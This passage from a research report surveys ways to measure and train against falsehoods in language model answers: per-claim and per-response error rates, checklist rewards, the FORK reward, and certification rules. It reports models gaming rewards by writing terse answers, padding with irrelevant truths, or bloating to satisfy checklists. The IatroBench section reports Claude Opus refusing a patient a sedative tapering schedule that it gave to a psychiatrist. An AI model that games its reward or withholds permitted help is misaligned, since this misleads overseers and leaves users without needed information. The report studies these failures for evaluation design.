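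The researchers next trained a model on pairs of answers, one more precise than the other. The more precise answer was often shorter because it left out false statements, and the model learned to write much shorter answers. The researchers therefore used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. The resulting model had a precision of 67.8% and a win rate of 37.8%. Reinforcement learning with the relevance term gave almost the same precision, 68.1%, but a higher win rate, 54.4%.

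No people checked any of these results. Xilun Chen and colleagues give the cost of human checking as the reason, and warn that training against VeriScore might have adapted the model to VeriScore's quirks. They reduced this risk by using different language models to run VeriScore in training and in testing, but a weakness in VeriScore's method would affect both.

### Rewarding only error-free responses

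A reward can also use the any-error rule. Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a response a reward of 1 if a language model found no contradiction between the response and passages retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. Claims that the passages neither confirmed nor contradicted did not lower the reward.

With this reward, padding never helps, because a response with a detected error scores 0 whatever else it contains, and a response without one already scores the maximum of 1. But giving shorter answers helps a lot, as it does with any per-response measure. A response that says nothing always scores 1.

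Training therefore needs another way to keep the model from saying too little. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which discourages drastic changes in style. With a weak penalty, the model exploited the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, another small open model, learned to shorten its biographies mostly by leaving out false claims. The biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. False claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). This is a much better trade-off than asking GPT-4o for shorter biographies, which by the earlier estimate removed about 8.5 true claims for every error avoided. But Qwen3-8B started with far more errors, so it had more to gain from cutting.

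Tong Chen and colleagues report that the per-claim error rate on biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8% after training with a reward given only to responses with no errors. Pooling the claims from all biographies gives rates of 71% and 37%, so the reported figures are probably averages of each biography's rate. The typical biography still contained several errors after training.

A reward based on VeriScore lowered the error rate on biographies to 51.7%. On a second test, WildHallucinations, the error rates were nearly the same, 29.2% with the all-or-nothing reward and 29.5% with VeriScore. The rewards differed more in their effect on general helpfulness, measured with AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests. The original model scored 54.7, the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward 53.9, and the one trained on VeriScore 42.2. Tong Chen and colleagues attribute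 the drop to irrelevant truths and vague, trivially true statements. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and the model again exploited the score with less relevant truths. This suggests that counting per claim was part of the problem, since the all-or-nothing reward also looked only for contradictions.

The AlpacaEval score may have stayed stable partly because of when training stopped. The researchers ended a run if the model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

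A second group got a less favourable result. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a reward of 1 only if a response had no unsupported or contradicted sentence. In early runs with one of their two models, responses became much shorter within a few training steps, so they added a penalty for very short answers. They also tried rewarding only coverage of a checklist of key points, and a combination that gave half the weight to full support, 40% to coverage and 10% to a judge's preference. The table shows averages over four test sets, with claims counted as factual sentences:

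| Model and reward | Fully supported responses | Coverage score | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Combination | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
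| Combination | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward more than doubled the share of fully supported responses for the DeepSeek model but cut its coverage score by more than half. Wang and colleagues penalized unconfirmed sentences as well as contradicted ones, which gives a model more incentive to omit content than Tong Chen and colleagues' reward does. The two groups also trained different models and measured content differently, so it is hard to say how much this rule contributed. The combination improved support and coverage for both models, although it produced fewer fully supported responses than the all-or-nothing reward.

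### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

The checklist-only rows show the opposite failure. Trained only on checklists, Qwen3-4B more than doubled its number of claims, and more than 90% of its responses contained at least one unsupported claim. Developers often train models on checklists, also called rubrics, when a question has no single right answer. A language model judges whether the response satisfies each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied.

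In the medical and scientific checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the weight was on items that a response satisfies by including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style of explanation. Only 8.6% was on items that require correctness or the absence of something undesirable. It is much easier to list facts an answer should contain than to list every way it could be wrong or long-winded.

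Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical checklists, and its responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three frontier models then compared these responses with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

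A per-claim error rate would probably have missed this damage. Among responses to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the checklist items asking for content tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was close to zero (−0.01). These correlations don't prove that the checklist items caused the errors.

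Other work has found the same gap between the training score and quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), judges from two model families compared answers to clinical questions without seeing a checklist. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs, and the other in nearly all of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that an independent measure of quality rose at first, peaked and then declined, while the training score kept improving. A developer who watches only the training score therefore can't tell when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* proposes dropping some checklist items at random at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template.

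### Requiring each sentence to be necessary and correct

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat coverage of the checklist as recall and add a stricter kind of precision. Their reward, FORK, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
2. A grader matches each checklist item to the units that help satisfy it. Each item has one credit, which its matching units share equally.
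3. The grader sets a threshold for the response. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The grader separately decides whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall R is the weighted share of checklist items that the response satisfies.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

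With β = 1 this is the ordinary harmonic mean, and a higher β gives recall more weight.

Take the earlier checklist for Marie Curie, with her Nobel Prizes (importance 2), her discoveries (2), her X-ray units (1) and her death in 1934 (1), and suppose each fact takes one sentence. With β = 1, the rewards would be:

| Response | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes, discoveries and a wrong year of death | 67% | 67% | 0.67 |
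| The same with forty obvious truths | 5% | 67% | 0.09 |
| Prizes only | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Prizes and discoveries | 100% | 67% | 0.80 |

Deleting the false sentence raises the reward, but padding the response or cutting it to one sentence lowers it. Repetition also lowers the reward. If three sentences all mention her discoveries and nothing else on the list, each gets a third of a credit, so with a threshold of one half, none would count as necessary.

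Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and tested it on medical questions. GPT-5.4 graded the results, and the win rate is how often it preferred a trained model's response to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Checklist coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
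| Coverage with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Training on checklist coverage nearly quadrupled response length and almost halved precision. In one example, a user asked whether allergies cause coughing. The model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", then gave the same advice again in more detail, and repeated this several times. A model trained on science questions solved a calculus problem correctly, then added a verification step that contradicted its result.

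FORK kept most of the gain in recall with responses less than half as long. With β = 1.25, recall matched that of the coverage reward (35.8%), and precision was 49.0%. The improvement was smaller on science questions, where precision was 45.1% with FORK, 33.5% with the coverage reward and 41.8% without training.

The two grading items added in the third row required every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They made little difference, probably because they were only two items on a long list. FORK applies the same two requirements to each sentence, so every unnecessary or false sentence lowers the reward.

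Unlike the factual precision discussed so far, FORK's precision also counts true but unnecessary sentences as failures, so the 46.8% of units that failed is not an error rate. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the untrained model, 3.77 for the coverage reward and 4.81 for FORK. By this measure, FORK avoided most of the harm done by training on coverage but did not make the model more accurate than before training. The gain over the untrained model came mainly from more complete and safer answers.

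The win rates also depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. Ryu and colleagues tested a simpler variant of FORK that judges precision with criteria written before training. It beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under the main instructions and in 88.6% under a different set. FORK with β = 1 beat the untrained model in 68.0% and 84.8%, respectively. Its advantage over the untrained model therefore looks reliable, but its advantage over the simpler variant does not, because the variant had the higher win rate under the second set of instructions.

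## Choosing what a falsehood standard should count

A certifier faces the same problem as someone who designs a training reward, because developers will try to improve whatever figure determines whether they pass. The certifier should therefore start by considering how errors harm the people who rely on the answers, and choose the figure on that basis.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Each invented citation in a court filing does separate damage because someone has to spend time tracing it. On this basis, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) of the Oregon Court of Appeals, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, fined a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The total was $2,000 for two invented cases and one invented statement of law. The fine depends on the number of errors per response, so adding genuine citations would not reduce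 it. A court would favour this count over the per-response rate because a filing with fifteen invented cases wastes more time than a filing with one.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a later decision in which the same court applied the formula to 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations. The total came to at least $16,500, but the court capped the sanction. An evaluator can likewise count no more than a set number of errors per response. With a cap of one, the average count is the per-response error rate, and with no cap it is the average number of errors per response. A cap above one suits harm that grows with the number of errors only up to a point.

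For a dosage plan, the per-response rate fits better. Suppose a system writes a six-week schedule for coming off a sedative and gets one of the 42 daily doses wrong. The per-claim error rate is only 2.4%, but a patient who follows the schedule will take a wrong dose. Patients and hospitals would want to know how many schedules contain any mistake. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues report a similar figure for medical advice in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They gave AI systems real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and measured the share of cases in which following the advice could cause severe harm. That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems.

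The per-claim error rate suits a historian who asks for a long timeline of Marie Curie's life and uses one date from it. If that date is as likely to be wrong as any other claim in the timeline, the per-claim rate is the chance that it is false. Developers of systems that write long answers would also favour this measure, because it doesn't penalise length. But readers don't need to be told obvious truths, such as that Curie breathed, so the evaluator should leave these out of the count, for example with the filter that Jiang and colleagues developed.

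None of these rates measures harm from what an answer leaves out. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions of an appropriate action. They also found that if the doctor did nothing, there was potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any of the AI systems.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has ten days' supply left of the sedative alprazolam and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus explained the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule. When the question seemed to come from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule all five times. Omission harm, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 2.0 for the answers to the patient and 0.2 for those to the psychiatrist.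 Two of the answers to the psychiatrist also received a point for harmful content, so a measure that ignores omissions might well rate the refusals higher.

Patients who can't reach a doctor would want a standard to include coverage as well as errors, but a developer worried about lawsuits over bad advice might prefer a limit on errors alone.

But omissions are hard to grade. Claude Opus scored the responses in this example, following a protocol written by a physician. A second AI judge found no harmful omission in 87% of the responses in which Claude Opus had found one. Gringras blames the second judge's scoring instructions, because two physicians who used them agreed with that judge about as well as with each other. A vague instruction to look for omissions is therefore not enough, and a list of what each answer should contain is probably safer.

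### Four tests for a measure

Whatever the harm, a measure shouldn't reward changes that make answers worse or leave them no better. Four tests check for this:

- **Padding:** adding an obvious truth should not improve the score.
- **Splitting:** splitting the same sentence differently should not change the score.
- **Deletion:** deleting a useful truth should not improve the score.
- **Falsehood:** adding a false claim should worsen the score.

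The table applies them to the main measures described so far. It assumes a perfect checker and a response that already contains both true and false claims. For measures that use a list of facts, the list stays fixed.

| Measure | Padding | Splitting | Deletion | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-claim error rate | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Per-claim error rate after Jiang and colleagues' filter | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
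| FActScore with length penalty | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Per-response error rate | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Errors per response | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| F1 at K | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Coverage of a list | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| F1 of precision and list coverage | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| GAMUT | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| FORK | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

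Some of these failures are much worse than others. The filter fails the padding test only because it misses some obvious truths, and padding adds little to an F1 score based on a list.

FActScore's length penalty can reward adding a false claim to a short response. A response with five true claims scores 36.8%, and adding a false sixth claim raises the score to 42.8%, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighs the loss of precision. FORK fails the deletion test because its lists may be incomplete. If a useful fact is missing from the list, FORK treats it as unnecessary, so deleting it from the response raises the reward.

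No measure in the table passes all four tests, mainly because it is hard to pass both the splitting test and the falsehood test. A measure that registers every additional falsehood has to count them, and the count depends on what the splitter treats as one claim. The per-response rate avoids this problem by recording only whether a response contains an error, but it therefore doesn't register a second error. GAMUT and other lists avoid it because the evaluator chooses the items in advance, but they miss falsehoods about anything not on the list.

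An evaluator could instead count the corrections an editor would have to make. Placing Gongju in Japan would then be one mistake, even if the splitter repeats it in two claims. This count would pass all four tests if editors agreed on what one correction is, but they may not.

Even a measure that passed all four tests could reward terse answers. The deletion test covers only true claims, so a system can still improve its score by dropping the claims it is least sure of. The evaluator would also have to measure coverage.

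### The same dispute in manufacturing

Quality engineers disagree about a similar choice of denominator. Six Sigma, a quality programme that Motorola introduced in 1986, aims for fewer than 3.4 defects per million "opportunities", or chances for a defect. Lecture slides from Florida International University (FIU, 2012) describe 327 units with 92 opportunities each and 21 defects in total, which is 0.064 defects per unit, or about 700 per million opportunities. Defects per unit correspond to errors per response, and defects per opportunity correspond to errors per claim.

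A company can lower its defect rate by counting more opportunities for a defect, which an article on iSixSigma, a website for quality engineers, calls "denominator management". In the article's example, a resistor has two soldered leads and one fails a strength test, so the defect rate is one in two. If a manager also counts the joints on both sides of the circuit board and the holes that the leads pass through, there are eight opportunities and the rate falls to one in eight, although the resistor is just as faulty.

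In *When is Six Sigma not Six Sigma?*, Schneiderman objects that there is no accepted test for what counts as an opportunity, and expects two knowledgeable groups to produce very different lists. Companies can also add opportunities that customers don't care about, which is much like padding an answer. Schneiderman suggests weighting opportunities by their importance to the customer, and would rather track plain defects and defect rates than convert them to a Six Sigma score.

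Counting opportunities for error is meant to allow fair comparisons between simple and complex work. iSixSigma's *Six Sigma Opportunity Counting* describes two hypothetical teams. One matches invoices to orders and has errors in 5% of its work, while the other compiles complicated reports for government agencies and has errors in 20%. Most managers would praise the invoice team, although the report team is ten times more accurate after adjusting for complexity. For this to be true, a report would need roughly forty times as many opportunities for error as an invoice. The article adds that a team doesn't need to count opportunities if it only wants to know whether it is improving.

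A per-claim error rate helps compare an AI system that writes two-paragraph answers with one that writes ten-paragraph answers. For tracking one system over time, errors per response is simpler and harder to manipulate, as long as answers stay about the same length.

### A combined rule

A certifier can combine several metrics so that a developer who games one does badly on another. Evans and colleagues suggest doing this.

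A federal regulation, *42 CFR § 483.45* (2020), requires US nursing homes to keep their medication error rate below 5% and to keep residents free of significant medication errors. According to NursingHome411's *Fact Sheet Medication Errors* (2023), the denominator of the error rate includes doses that a doctor ordered but staff didn't give. Staff therefore can't improve the rate by skipping difficult doses, the way an AI system can by leaving out difficult claims.

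A rule for AI answers could have six parts:

1. Every system answers the same fixed set of prompts.
2. The certifier uses one version of the claim splitter for all systems.
3. There is a ceiling on the per-response error rate and another on errors per response.
4. There is a floor on coverage, based on a list of important facts for each prompt.
5. The certifier publishes how long each system's responses are.
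6. Comparisons between systems use responses of similar length.

The two ceilings make up for each other's weaknesses. Another falsehood in an already faulty response doesn't change the per-response rate, but it raises errors per response. Splitting a false sentence into more claims can change errors per response, but it leaves the per-response rate the same. Padding improves neither figure, and the floor on coverage limits how much a system can leave out.

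To see how this works on a single response, suppose the limits are no false claims and a weighted coverage of at least 60%, using the earlier list of four facts about Marie Curie:

| Biography | False claims | Weighted coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong year of death | 1 | 67% | Fails on errors |
| Original with forty obvious truths | 1 | 67% | Fails on errors |
| "Marie Curie was a physicist" | 0 | 0% | Fails on coverage |
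| Original without the year of death | 0 | 67% | Passes |
| Original with the correct year | 0 | 83% | Passes |

The last two biographies pass, although the last one is better. A floor gives developers no reason to go beyond it, so the certifier should also publish the coverage figures.

The prompts have to be fixed, and they have to be private so that developers can't train on them. Wu and colleagues had two models memorize the public part of their benchmark. Both then scored nearly perfectly on the public part but not on the private part, so a gap between the two scores would expose this kind of cheating. The prompts should also resemble what users really ask. Evans and colleagues suggest checking a system's first few hundred conversations after release, if the users consent, because a system might behave differently in a test.

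A frozen splitter can still be gamed. If it treats a long sentence as one claim, a developer could train a system to pack several doubtful details into one sentence, so three mistakes count as one. The ceiling on the per-response rate limits the benefit, since the response still counts as faulty. If the certifier later adopts a better splitter, it should rescore the old responses so results from different years stay comparable.

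The floor on coverage requires someone to write the lists. Wu and colleagues show that this can be done in medicine, where specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for 100 cases. In fields without such lists, an evaluator could ask the system whether a user would change their mind significantly after researching the topic for a day, a question that Evans and colleagues suggest users ask. The answer might reveal an omission, but only if the system answers honestly.

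Average length is not enough to detect padding, because a system can put most of the padding into a few responses. The certifier should publish the median number of claims per response and the number in the shortest and longest tenth of responses. *Beyond Precision* also reports the number of claims per listed fact, which padding would raise without raising coverage.

Matching for length can reverse a comparison. Suppose system A writes short responses to 80% of prompts and long ones to the rest, while system B does the opposite. Their per-response error rates are:

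| Responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Short (10 claims) | 12% | 10% |
| Long (50 claims) | 45% | 40% |
| All | 18.6% | 34% |

System B is more reliable at both lengths, but its overall rate is almost twice as high because it writes more long responses. The certifier could sort existing responses by length, but a system may write short answers to easy questions and long ones to hard questions, so length would be confounded with difficulty. The certifier could avoid this by asking every system for the same length, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o. However, an instruction to be brief can cause errors, so the ceilings should apply to responses at the system's normal length.

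### How large the test has to be

Suppose a certifier checks 300 responses and finds no errors. If the true per-response error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The certifier can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses without an error. Evans and colleagues estimate that measuring a falsehood rate of one in a thousand inputs takes thousands of inputs, and conclude that evaluators would have to automate at least part of the work.

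A system also needs a measured error rate below the ceiling to show convincingly that its true rate meets the standard. If the ceiling is 5% and the certifier checks 300 responses, the certifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the ceiling only if at most 8 responses (2.7%) contain an error.

Nursing home inspections use much smaller samples. The 2013 *Survey and Cert Letter 13-36* from CMS, the US agency that oversees nursing homes, set the minimum at 25 opportunities for a medication error. If errors are independent, a home that gets 10% of its doses wrong has a 27% chance of making at most one error in 25, which would meet the 5% limit.

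Estimating a per-claim rate may seem easier, because 300 responses can contain thousands of claims. But claims from the same response are not independent. If every response has m claims and the within-response correlation is ρ, then:

equivalent number of independent claims = total claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If claims in the same response have a correlation of 0.2, 3,000 claims from 300 responses are equivalent to about 1,070 independent claims (3,000 / 2.8). If 2% of the claims are false, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 2.8%. Treating all 3,000 claims as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 1.5% to 2.5%.

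Checking more claims per response adds little. With 50 claims in each of the 300 responses, the certifier would check 15,000 claims, five times as many, but they would be worth only about 1,390 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, a response is worth at most five independent claims, however long it is. To estimate a per-claim rate, the certifier therefore does better to check ten random claims in each of many responses than every claim in a few. To estimate the per-response rate, the certifier still has to check whole responses.

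Responses usually differ in length, so that formula is only approximate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one test to another. If response i has Tᵢ claims, of which Fᵢ are false, and p is the pooled error rate, Miller's formula becomes:

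standard error = √[(F₁ − pT₁)² + (F₂ − pT₂)² + … + (Fₙ − pTₙ)²] / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

Suppose p is 2% and each response has ten claims, so each is expected to have 0.2 errors. Seven responses with one error each contribute 7 × 0.8² = 4.5 to the sum under the root. If one response has all seven errors and the other six have none, the seven contribute 46.5. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the second estimate is much less certain because it depends heavily on one bad response.

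The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions, and an AI certifier should likewise publish the number of responses next to the number of claims. Free software, including the Python library *evalci* (2026), can do these calculations.

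Using the same prompts for every system also makes comparisons more precise, because some prompts are hard for all of them. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two systems on each prompt and then averaging the differences. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.)

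Suppose 20% of one system's responses and 15% of another's contain an error, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the certifier needs about 450 shared prompts. If the two systems answered different prompts, it would need about 900 per system.

Even a very large test of this kind measures only average behaviour. Evans and colleagues propose also searching for the inputs that produce the worst falsehoods. They doubt any system could avoid all of these, but suggest the weaker requirement that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. An evaluator could test this by asking follow-up questions after each false answer.

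### Do several limits make comparison harder?

A rule with several limits is harder to explain than a single score, and buyers may struggle to choose between two systems that both pass. Evans and colleagues suggest that standards could differ between fields, such as legal information and television recommendations, and that they should rise over time, which would make comparison even harder.

This is a small problem for certification, where a system passes if it meets every limit, just as a nursing home has to meet both of its medication limits. Ranking the systems that pass is harder. A single score makes this easier, but only by settling the trade-offs in advance. In the earlier F1 at K example, raising K from 11 to 12 put the long answerer ahead of the short one. A buyer who sees errors and coverage separately can decide which matters more for their use.

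A certifier could still choose one headline figure for each field. For dosage plans, it might rank systems by their per-response error rate at a fixed length, after excluding any that miss the coverage floor. It should choose the figure before testing begins, because developers currently decide which improvement to advertise.

Several limits also give a good system more chances to fail through bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of three limits, independently, it has only an 86% chance of meeting all three. Larger tests would reduce this risk. Allowing developers to retake the test would too, but it would also make bad systems more likely to pass, since one with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.
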